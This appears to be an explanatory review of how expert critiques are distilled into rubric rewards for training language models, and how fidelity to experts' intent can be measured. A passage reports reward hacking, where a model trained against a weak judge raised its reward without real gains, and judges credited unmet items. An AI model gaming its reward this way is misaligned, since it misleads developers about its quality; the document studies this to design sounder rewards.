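# Measuring Whether Rubric Rewards Preserve the Intent of Expert Critiques

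## How an expert's critique becomes a training reward

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by scoring the text a model produces and adjusting the model to make higher-scoring text more likely. In arithmetic and programming, a short program can check the answer and supply the score. No such program exists for medical advice, legal analysis or short stories, so developers rely on experts to critique the model's outputs. In a critique, an expert describes in free prose what is wrong or right with an output, and often why. Training produces far more outputs than experts could read, so developers condense a set of critiques into a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a second language model score outputs against it.

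Rubrics come from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check one at a time with repeatable results. Each criterion, such as "names the correct dose", is called a rubric item. An item usually has a weight, a number for how much it matters. A language model called the judge checks outputs against the items. Its finding on each item, normally met or unmet, is called a verdict. A formula combines the verdicts into one number, the rubric reward.

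Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that uses this number. The model writes several outputs for one prompt, each output receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like those with higher rewards more likely. An older approach takes the reward from a model trained on human preferences. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) object that such a reward is only a number and hard to interpret, whereas a rubric shows which criteria produced the score.

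### The reward formula

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes as the default. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, put the sum on a common scale by dividing it by the highest total an output could earn:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *w* is the weight of an item and *v* is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for unmet. An item with a negative weight describes a fault and subtracts points when the judge finds it. If the penalties outweigh the credits, the toolkit sets the reward to 0.

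Studies differ in how they turn a rubric into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases faults as things an output avoids, so that every item adds points, and divides the points earned by the sum of all the weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative items but gives credit for each fault that is absent. Some developers instead have the judge read the whole rubric and return one overall rating.

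### An invented example

Here is an invented case. A parent asks a chatbot about a feverish baby under three months old. A doctor who reviews the answer writes that it lists causes before saying the baby must be seen today, and that the list could have been left out. The developers turn this critique into three items:

- says the baby needs same-day care (5 points)
- lists likely causes (2 points)
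- uses clear language (1 point)

The positive weights add up to 8. A clearly written answer that lists the causes and then calls for same-day care meets all three items and earns 8/8, or 1. Putting the call for same-day care first doesn't change the reward, but leaving out the list lowers it to 6/8, or 0.75. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the order the doctor wanted or the doctor's permission to omit the list.

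### From critiques to weighted items

The process begins with a collection of critiques, and these collections differ greatly in size and form. In a study from the investment firm Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a model to rewrite questions into better search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, based on whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) used far more feedback, but it was less detailed. Clinicians gave star ratings and short free-text comments on AI-written notes of about 22,000 patient visits. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert evaluator writes a detailed critique of a short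 story and then gives the story a precise score.

A collection of critiques, whatever its size, includes only the faults that experts noticed and mentioned in the outputs they saw. Bansal and colleagues warn that the blind spots of a small group of experts can pass through the rubric into the trained model. Their judge applied criteria drawn from about 100 graded examples to roughly 630,000 outputs, eight rewrites for each of 79,000 training questions.

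A critique usually makes several points at once, and these must be separated, most often by a language model. The doctor's sentence about the baby contains at least three: the answer should call for same-day care, it should give that advice first, and it can leave out the list of causes. Zhou and colleagues instruct OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn clinicians' comments into short yes/no questions that each deal with one thing. Such questions are easy to judge, but it is hard to turn a remark about how two parts of an answer relate into a question about only one part.

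Many of the points overlap, so the next step is to merge them into a list of manageable length. Zhou and colleagues convert each question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, group questions with very similar numbers, and have GPT-4o write a single question for each group. They then discard questions that don't apply to every patient visit or that depend on another part of the note. To check that the judge can enforce each question, they take ten notes that satisfy it, have a language model rewrite each note so that it fails, and drop the question if the judge catches fewer than 70% of the failures. Finally, they search for the set of questions that covers the most comments with the least overlap. This left 25 questions for the part of the note about diagnosis and treatment. The researchers used this checklist to evaluate notes and did not train a model on it, but the same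 steps could produce a training rubric.

Each of these filters can remove something an expert cared about. One question asked whether the plan covered every chronic condition discussed, and it was dropped as not generally applicable, presumably because some patients have none. The same rule would keep an item about babies under three months out of a checklist meant for all medical answers. Such an item can survive only if developers write a separate rubric for each prompt, as Gunjal and colleagues do. When several questions are merged, the new question tends to be vaguer than any of the originals. The Vanguard rubric came down to four items: whether a rewrite keeps the question's intent, keeps its names and other key entities, makes it more specific, and is well formed. Four items may be enough for a one-line search query, but a medical answer can go wrong in many more ways.

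The next step is to weight the rubric items. Critiques give little direct guidance on this because people rarely attach numbers to their complaints. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* lists the main options: the rubric's designers can set the weights, or an algorithm can learn them from preferences, derive them from correlations among the items, or change them during training. Bansal and colleagues got their weights from the experts, who gave 0.35 to intent, 0.15 to good form, and 0.25 to each of the other two items. In the short-story study, a language model infers the relative weights from the critiques and scores. Zhou and colleagues use no weights, so every question counts equally.

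Even experts who set weights deliberately may misplace them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of AI agents and found that 10 of 48 gave more points to the less essential items. A panel of five expert personas simulated by a language model decided which items were essential, so some of the ten cases may reflect the panel's errors rather than the rubric writers'. A developer who has to infer importance from the tone of a critique has less to go on than these rubric writers, who chose the weights themselves.

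### From weighted items to a trained model

The judge can now score any output, including outputs no expert has seen. Rao and Callison-Burch query the judge separately about each item, so that a good impression on one item does not affect the verdict on the next. The judge's most common error is marking an item as met when it is not. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the claim the item required, or that met only half of a two-part item.

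Training then compares the rewards of outputs written for the same prompt. *CriPO* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which belongs to an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

A positive *A* makes similar outputs more likely, and a negative *A* makes them less likely. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The three answers about the baby received rewards of 1, 1 and 0.75, which average about 0.92, so training on this group would steer the model away from the answer without the list.

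Because only differences within a group matter, an item that none of the outputs meets contributes nothing to learning, however many points it carries. This is a serious problem for pass/fail rewards. In the Vanguard study, outputs received different scores in only 6.5% of groups under a pass/fail reward. A graded measure of search success raised that share to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to 44.6%. Although the rubric created few additional differences, it changed what the model learned. The model trained with the graded measure alone found an answer among its first three search results for 71.9% of questions, no better than searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%. This is evidence that about 100 explained grades can provide useful information for training, although these figures measure search results, not the experts' opinion of the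 trained model.

A rising reward can also be misleading. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with a weak judge, the reward climbed steeply, while the score from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge removed most of that gap. Even then, models that compared outputs without seeing the rubric preferred the version from before training. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics omitted important kinds of failure. Those rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. A rubric distilled from critiques can also have gaps, but they will be different ones that depend on what the experts happened to criticize.

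### Rubrics that do not come from critiques

Much of the research on rubric rewards uses rubrics that were not derived from critiques. The most direct method is to have experts write the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of financial and legal questions, experts wrote criteria and gave each a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Independent experts then reviewed the finished rubrics, and agreement on the validity of the criteria reached 93.9%. With this method, nobody has to infer what the expert meant, but writing the criteria takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Some teams reduce the work by having a language model draft the rubric and asking experts to correct it.

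A cheaper method starts from a reference answer, a good answer that already exists. Gunjal and colleagues gave reference answers to a language model, which listed 7 to 20 things that a response to the same prompt should contain or avoid. They also trained models on rubrics from different sources for the same medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, the one trained on rubrics from reference answers scored 35.9%, and the one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0%. A reference answer can apparently stand in for the expert fairly well, at least when a language model grades responses against a physician-written rubric. The experiment did not include rubrics distilled from critiques.

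Reference answers are less informative about failure. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the rubric items describing pitfalls, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that anticipating a model's most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field, which their automatically generated items may have lacked.

Developers can also infer a rubric from preferences. They give a language model pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected, and have it generate criteria that would explain the choices. Even if an expert made the choices, the criteria are only conjectures about the expert's reasons.

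Critiques identify failures the expert observed and give the expert's reasons. They may concern a whole output, like the doctor's remark, or a single passage, like the inline comments that *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses to learn reusable criteria. Because the expert is responding to one output rather than setting a standard for all of them, whoever distils the critique must work out how far each remark applies to other outputs and how many points it deserves.

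## What it means to preserve an expert's intent

Fidelity is the degree to which a rubric reward ranks outputs as the experts who wrote the critiques would, for the reasons they would give. A developer can check it by comparing the reward with what the expert wrote in the critique, the standard they were applying when they wrote it, and what they would say about outputs they have not seen. A rubric can match one of these without matching the others.

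The doctor who reviewed the answer about a feverish baby complained that it listed causes before calling for same-day care. The developers could turn this complaint into a single item, "tells the parent to have the baby seen today before saying anything else". That item closely matches the complaint, but the doctor's standard was probably broader, perhaps that any medical answer should open with the most urgent advice. The item wouldn't help grade an answer about a burn, where the urgent advice is to cool the skin under running water. It would also give full marks to a new answer about the same baby that opens with the call for same-day care and then recommends aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness in children. The doctor would reject that answer, but never wrote about aspirin because no earlier answer had mentioned it.

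Knowing an expert's standard isn't always enough to predict their new judgments. A developer who knows that a doctor wants urgent advice first still can't tell whether the doctor would prefer a well-ordered answer with a small error or an accurate answer in the wrong order.

A rubric can also predict an expert's choices without containing the expert's standard. If the answers that skip the causes are also shorter, the item "uses fewer than 80 words" would match the doctor's choice every time. Training on that item could shorten the answers until they left out the signs that mean a parent should go to hospital.

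A criterion's wording can also hide the standard, because two people may use the same words for different things. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine software practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which turns criteria into automatic checks, and asked them to evaluate a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether if the tweet contained only "#Nike", while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hashtag symbol, which suited only the person who wanted the name.

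A critique is therefore evidence of what the expert wants, and a rubric that merely repeats it may still have low fidelity.

### Consistency, readability and benchmark scores

Consistency is easier to measure than fidelity, and developers can mistake it for fidelity. A rubric is consistent to the extent that different judges, or repeated runs of one judge, give the same verdicts when using it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics by finding the clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most and having a language model rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the thresholds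 the researchers had set in advance. The rubrics were the benchmarks' own annotation guidelines, but a developer who clarified a rubric distilled from critiques in the same way could see a similar gain in consistency and mistake it for a gain in fidelity.

Judges can agree with each other because they share habits that experts don't have. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that sharing a rubric's structure alone restored 62% of the total agreement among judges. The gap between judges and people also depends on the subject. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people on a rubric for task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics. Consistency among judges is therefore least informative on the subjective questions for which developers most need critiques.

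People may be able to read a rubric, but the training reward comes from a judge using it, so *PReMISE* (2026) treats each pairing of judge and rubric as a separate evaluator. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, show how much a judge's verdicts can differ from what the rubric says. They reversed the meaning of medical rubric items while leaving the answers unchanged, so a judge following the items should have reversed its verdicts. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A few of the reversed items may have been faulty, since a language model wrote them, and a stronger judge might do much better, but an expert who approved those items would have learned little about the reward from this judge.

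A higher benchmark score is also weak evidence that a rubric reward preserves the experts' intent. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, score their models on HealthBench, which reflects the standards of the benchmark's physicians. Those standards may differ from those of the experts whose critiques a developer has collected. A model can also gain points by giving more complete answers while still making the mistake the experts criticized.

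### What a rubric leaves out and what it adds

In educational testing, the construct is the quality that examiners want to measure, such as skill in arithmetic. A test can measure the wrong thing in two basic ways. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as when an arithmetic exam has no questions on division. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when weak readers lose points because the questions are hard to read.

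The three-item rubric for the feverish baby has both faults because it leaves out the order of the advice and rewards a list the doctor thought unnecessary.

Aich and colleagues turn both ideas into numbers. Their five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, propose objectives for a task, decide how important each one is, and rate how well each rubric item serves each objective. These ratings show how the rubric's points are spread over the objectives, and the researchers compare that spread with the importance of the objectives:

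$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W, A)$$

Here *W* is each objective's share of the total importance, and *A* is its share of the rubric's points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Low representativeness indicates construct underrepresentation. The researchers measure construct-irrelevant variance by contamination, the share of points that goes to objectives the panel considers background or irrelevant.

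With invented importance figures, the calculation for the baby rubric looks like this:

| Objective | Importance (*W*) | Share of points (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| Call for same-day care | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Give that advice first | 0.35 | 0 |
| Use clear language | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Explain likely causes | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Representativeness is about 0.77 and contamination is 0.25. If the developers replaced the item about causes with a 2-point item about order, representativeness would rise to about 0.96 and contamination would fall to 0.

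A simpler measure, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975 and deals with one item at a time. Each member of a panel votes on whether the item is essential:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

*N* is the size of the panel and *n* is the number who vote yes. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and a unanimous yes gives 1. The researchers also calculate what share of its score an output keeps if it fails one essential item and meets all the others. Across the study's 60 expert-written rubrics, that share averaged 95% when the failed item was the essential one with the fewest points.

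To test whether the measures detect real faults, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged these rubrics. Replacing half the items with ones that graded the wrong objective lowered the average content validity ratio by 1.85 standard deviations. Deleting half the items left that ratio intact, since the remaining items were as essential as before, and lowered representativeness by only 0.38 standard deviations. Representativeness fell by the same amount when the researchers made items needlessly strict or easy to game, so a low value doesn't show that anything is missing. Contamination did not change significantly under any of the eight kinds of damage to the items. The measures worked better in combination. A simple classifier using all 17 identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a leading language model that read the rubric.

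Some of the measures can also give higher scores to badly written rubrics. Merging two items into one raised the rubrics' average relevance by 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged item relates to more of the task. A developer who chose rubrics by average relevance would favour merged items that a judge can't score unambiguously.

The panel is the main obstacle to using these numbers as measures of fidelity. GPT-5.5 creates the five simulated experts from the task instructions and gives them no critiques, so the results compare a rubric with one model's interpretation of the task. A real expert's unusual demand could count as contamination, even though it may be the reason for consulting that expert. Developers could avoid this by taking the objectives from the critiques and asking the people who wrote the critiques to decide how important each objective is.

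### From agreement to intent

Another way to test a rubric is to compare its scores with experts' choices between outputs. If they usually match, it is tempting to conclude that the rubric preserves what the experts want. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The rubric's scores agree with the experts' recorded choices.
2. Those choices reflect what the experts want.
3. The agreement comes from the rubric.
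4. The rubric and the experts favour the same outputs for the same reasons.
5. The agreement will continue on the outputs that training produces.
6. Therefore the rubric preserves the experts' intent.

Developers can measure the agreement in premise 1 directly if they use held-out preferences, which are choices that were not used to write or tune the rubric. Agreement with the choices behind the rubric may show only that the developers copied them.

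It is harder to establish whether choices reflect what experts want, because there is no independent record of quality to check them against. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work both by comparing pairs and by scoring it with expert-written rubrics. The researchers used different prompts to produce work at three intended levels of quality. The pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. This favours choices as a record of expert opinion, at least for the kind of differences the prompts created. However, Yang and colleagues caution that each method is itself a definition of quality, and that raters who agree may be responding to the same superficial cues.

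The rubric may also get credit for agreement that the judge would have reached without it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers with and without a rubric of five criteria, and they preferred the same answer both times in 91.5% of pairs. If experts had agreed with those rankings, the rubric could have explained very little of that agreement. Developers can check for this by scoring the same outputs without the rubric and seeing how much agreement with experts falls.

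Sometimes a rubric doesn't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two travel answers that each meet two of four criteria. One names two options with their costs, and the other is short and picks a single option. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. Unless the rubric specifies how to weigh the criteria against each other, it supports a verdict only if every permitted set of weights gives the same winner. The researchers gave six judges exact scores on each criterion and told them to declare no winner when the criteria conflicted. The judges named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts.

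Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke this rule when they worked from exact scores. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the responses themselves under a rubric with no stated trade-off, it chose a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Agreement that seems to come from the rubric can therefore come from the judge's unstated preference. This problem mainly affects judges that read a whole rubric and return one rating. In a weighted sum, the weights make the trade-offs explicit, though the expert might make different ones.

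Premise 4, about shared reasons, fails surprisingly often. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an expert compared two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters each. The expert preferred the second set and gave four reasons, including that the first set omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred the second set. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, but o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji and a statement in the second set that it met the limit.

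The researchers generalise this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. A language model splits the expert's explanation into separate reasons and matches each one to at most one reason from the judge:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

For comparison *k*, *H* is the number of reasons the expert gave and *S* is the total score for the matches, with partial matches counting as fractions. The best of 19 models averaged only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two picked the expert's preferred output about equally often. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found that models often chose the right output but gave a flawed critique, while right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics. This must be partly because a choice between two outputs is easy to get right by luck. These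 studies tested judges without rubrics distilled from critiques, but the same matching could compare an expert's reasons with the items that decided a rubric's score.

Different reasons for the same judgment matter most when the outputs change (premise 5). Outputs at the end of training may differ systematically from those the experts compared. The item about answers under 80 words matches the doctor's judgments only until the model starts leaving out essential advice. Agreement measured before training can't rule this out, so developers need fresh expert judgments of the trained model's outputs.

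### Experts who change their criteria

In a 2024 study, Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading the outputs changed their criteria, an effect the researchers named criteria drift. The idea of preserving intent seems to assume instead that experts know what they want before they see the outputs. Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained a name that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. One person twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

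The sessions lasted about an hour and involved software practitioners, so they can't show how quickly a doctor's or lawyer's criteria would settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs. They compare this to the way new court cases keep refining the law.

Later work has tried to build this into the method. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them in advance. Its designers argue that discovering criteria isn't enough, because a scoring rule must also separate one grade from the next and handle every input. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry. Researchers refine their categories by working through borderline cases, and they lose that opportunity when an AI judge must always return a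 verdict.

Because an expert's criteria can drift, a rubric's fidelity has to be judged against the standard the expert held at a particular time. A developer can still check whether a rubric matches the expert's current standard, and can have the expert regrade some old outputs after the criteria change. If the expert stands by the new standard and revises the old grades to fit it, the rubric should change as well. Not every change in criteria justifies changing the rubric, however. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators grew more familiar with their criteria over two rounds without clearly becoming more accurate, and that some valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. Asking the expert to explain the new grades helps distinguish a considered revision from fatigue or inconsistency.

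### Experts who disagree

The more serious objection is that experts disagree, so a rubric distilled from several people's critiques may have no single intent to preserve. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses about mental health with a shared rubric. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging their ratings produces what the researchers call "arithmetic compromises", scores that may represent none of the three approaches. Pooling their critiques could likewise produce a rubric that represents none of them, with one item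 rewarding an immediate referral to a crisis line and another rewarding a longer conversation first.

Some disagreement between experts has causes other than rival philosophies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Another 81.8% was specific to the case or unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Specifying cases better might therefore remove some disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of it. In law and finance, *PRBench* also found only moderate agreement between experts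 on individual rubric items.

Even when experts accept the same criteria, one person's scores can be a poor guide to another's preferences. Pan and colleagues examined comparisons in which people had rated two responses on several criteria and chosen an overall winner. They predicted a winner only when one response was rated at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Predictions from a person's own ratings contradicted that person's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Using the average of other people's ratings raised the figure to 28.8%. The increase came entirely from differences between people, because ratings from a single other person did about as badly as the average and no AI judge was involved.

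A developer can respond by naming whose intent the rubric should preserve, either one expert or a group whose members give similar reasons for their choices, and measuring fidelity separately for each. Where the psychiatrists' approaches conflict, somebody has to decide which one the model should follow, or when each applies. Otherwise, the relative weights of the rubric items will determine which approach the model follows, without any of the psychiatrists having agreed to it.

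## Comparing the rubric with the critiques it came from

The most direct check on a rubric is to compare it with the critiques behind it. A person or a language model splits each critique into points and looks for a rubric item that addresses each one. Coverage is the share of points that at least one item addresses. Traceability is the share of items that can be traced to a point in some critique, and it is low when the rubric's drafter added their own demands. A developer can also run the judge on the outputs the experts criticised and count how often its verdicts agree with the experts on the covered points.

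Suppose a second doctor reviews a different answer about the feverish baby. The doctor writes that it tells the parent to wait until morning and never names the signs that mean going straight to hospital. Together with the first doctor's critique, this makes five points to compare with the three-item rubric:

| Point in a critique | Matching item | Does the verdict agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The baby needs same-day care (first answer) | Says the baby needs same-day care | Yes, the answer meets the item |
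| That advice should come first | None | |
| The list of causes could go | Lists likely causes | No, the item rewards the list |
| Waiting until morning is wrong (second answer) | Says the baby needs same-day care | Yes, the answer fails the item |
| The warning signs are missing | None | |

The rubric covers three of the doctors' five points, so coverage is 60%. Two of its three items are traceable to the critiques. The third, clear language, is not, because neither doctor mentioned it. The verdicts agree with the doctors on two of the three covered points.

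The match for the list of causes is doubtful, because the doctor would let the answer omit the list while the rubric item awards 2 points for it. A stricter matcher would reject the pair, lowering coverage to 40% and raising verdict agreement to 100%. Multiplying the two figures gives 40% either way, because only two of the five points both appear in the rubric and receive the right verdict. Developers who report coverage alone can therefore raise it just by matching more loosely.

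One strict test is whether the item entails the point, meaning that any output that meets the item also satisfies the point. "Gives safe advice" is related to same-day care but doesn't entail it. *EvalAgent* (2025), a system that searches the web for evaluation criteria, uses a language model to check whether its criteria entail those that people wrote. The paper cautions that people's lists are incomplete, so recall of those lists is only a proxy for what people consider important. Critiques are incomplete too. Both doctors may want clear language and have seen no reason to mention it, so an expert should review any item that can't be traced to a critique before anyone deletes it.

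Partial matches are common, and a graded scale can record them. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) scores coverage from 1, for no mention of a point, to 5, for a clear expression of its core meaning. A 3 means key aspects or nuances are missing. The paper applies this scale to AI-written reviews of research ideas, but the scale would work equally well for rubric items.

A rubric should cover the critiques it came from, so its coverage of held-out critiques is more informative. *AutoLibra* (2025) derives metrics for AI agents from people's open-ended feedback. It generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those whose coverage is within 1% of the highest, and chooses the set whose metrics overlap least. It then repeats the search around that number of metrics until the results settle, usually within three rounds. Coverage was less than 5% worse for held-out records of agents'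 behaviour than for the records used to create the metrics. This suggests that people's complaints recur, although vague metrics would also cover new complaints easily. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour that accompanied the metrics lowered coverage by up to 30% on one set of tasks, so the wording of the criteria alone evidently didn't convey everything in the feedback.

### Experts' corrections to drafted rubrics

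Asking experts to correct a drafted rubric reveals errors that a coverage figure can hide. Moussa and colleagues did this with rubrics drawn directly from critiques. They chose papers whose reviewers broadly agreed and collected the peer reviews, which came from a machine-learning conference and from *eLife*, a life-sciences journal. The language model Claude 4 Sonnet copied out the sentences that assessed the underlying research idea. It then removed repetitions, rewrote the rest as standalone statements and labelled each as a major or minor strength or weakness. This produced 1,076 statements about 117 ideas.

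Six specialists checked the results and edited 79.1% of the rubrics, compared with 13.4% of the same model's summaries of the research ideas. Condensing the reviews was apparently much harder than condensing the papers. Common faults included wrong severity labels and statements about results or presentation, which the model should have left out. In a training rubric, a severity label would probably determine the item's weight, so a rubric could cover every point and still get the priorities wrong. An edit could correct a label or restore a missing criticism, so the 79.1% figure doesn't measure how much of the reviewers' meaning the model lost.

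The study also shows how much coverage depends on what counts as a point. The researchers excluded remarks about results, figures and writing because they wanted to evaluate ideas. A rubric could cover every remaining statement and still ignore much of what the reviewers wrote. A coverage figure is easier to interpret when developers report how many remarks they excluded.

Experts can also remove demands that a drafting model invented. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed a direction for each follow-up and stated the conditions it had to meet. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into task descriptions and rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits. In a project on forces between atoms, the revision removed an audit of the method's symmetry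 and a measurement of its speed from the success criteria, apparently because the scientist didn't share those demands. In another project, the draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the revision changed this to at least four. That edit left coverage unchanged but gave the judge something definite to check.

### Predicting an expert's comments

A rubric may list the right concerns without showing when an expert would raise each one. Yoshida and colleagues at Sakana AI test for this by having a language model predict experts' hidden comments. The model receives the rubric, a new document, and a passage on which an expert commented, and writes the comment the expert is likely to have made. A judge then scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail and with the same line of explanation.

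The criteria in these rubrics are longer than ordinary rubric items. Each has four parts:

- the conditions under which the expert comments
- the concern to raise, and how specific to be about it
- the boundaries that separate it from similar criteria
- examples of passages, with the comments that experts made on them

A language model writes the first version of the rubric from a set of training comments, with instructions to reproduce what the reviewers chose to remark on rather than write an ideal checklist. The researchers then improve the rubric in a loop. The model predicts a comment for each passage in the training documents and names the criteria it used, and the judge scores the prediction and explains the score. The model then receives the passage, its own comment and the reviewer's, the score, the explanation and the criteria, so that it can trace each mistake to a criterion. It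 can add a criterion for a missed concern, narrow one that is too broad, clarify a boundary or merge duplicates.

After ten rounds, the researchers choose the version that did best on a separate set of validation documents. They test it on further documents that played no part in writing or choosing the rubric. These were the average scores across nine tasks:

| What the model received besides the document and passage | Score out of 10 |
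|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 |
| Initial rubric | 4.66 |
| Rubric refined without linking comments to criteria | 4.78 |
| Rubric refined with the full method | 4.93 |

Simply copying the most similar past comment scored 1.58.

The comparison with past comments is the most useful for measuring fidelity. Those comments are in the reviewers' own words, so a rubric that predicts less well than the comments has probably lost something important. The initial rubric predicted less well in one task, annotating medical conversations, where it scored 6.72 and past comments scored 7.08. Refinement raised the rubric's score to 7.31. These differences are small relative to the variation between repeated runs. The comparison also somewhat favours the rubric, because the model wrote it from all the training comments but received only three past comments for each passage,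 so supplying all the comments would be a harder test.

Refinement didn't help everywhere. The final rubric scored slightly lower than the initial one in the education tasks (3.95 against 3.96) and the materials-science tasks (2.31 against 2.43).

The averages are limited evidence about human critiques because people wrote the comments in only two of the nine tasks, those on research proposals and essays. In the other seven, a language model wrote both the documents and the comments, using criteria from existing benchmarks. Because those comments were based on a definite list of criteria, such a list was presumably easier to recover from them. Scores with the refined rubric were higher than scores with no rubric by an average of 2.4 points on the seven synthetic tasks and 0.6 on the two with human comments. The cybersecurity task alone, where the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43, accounts for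 about a third of the total gain.

The two real tasks also have weaknesses. The score for research proposals rose from 3.00 to 3.42, which is within the variation between runs, and the data came from only 12 proposals and one reviewer. The improvement on essays, from 7.98 to 8.71, was clearer, but the model could already predict most comments on them without a rubric.

In the synthetic tasks, the criteria behind the comments are known, so the learned rubric can be checked against them, which is rarely possible with real comments. For six of the tasks, a judge compared the learned rubric with the original on recall (how well it covers the important original criteria) and precision (how well it avoids excessive or inappropriate ones). Refinement raised average recall from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10 and lowered precision from 7.99 to 7.80. More than half of the gain in recall came from the health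 task, where it rose from 3.00 to 6.80. Precision fell in four of the six tasks, most in cybersecurity, so some of the added criteria probably went beyond the original rubric.

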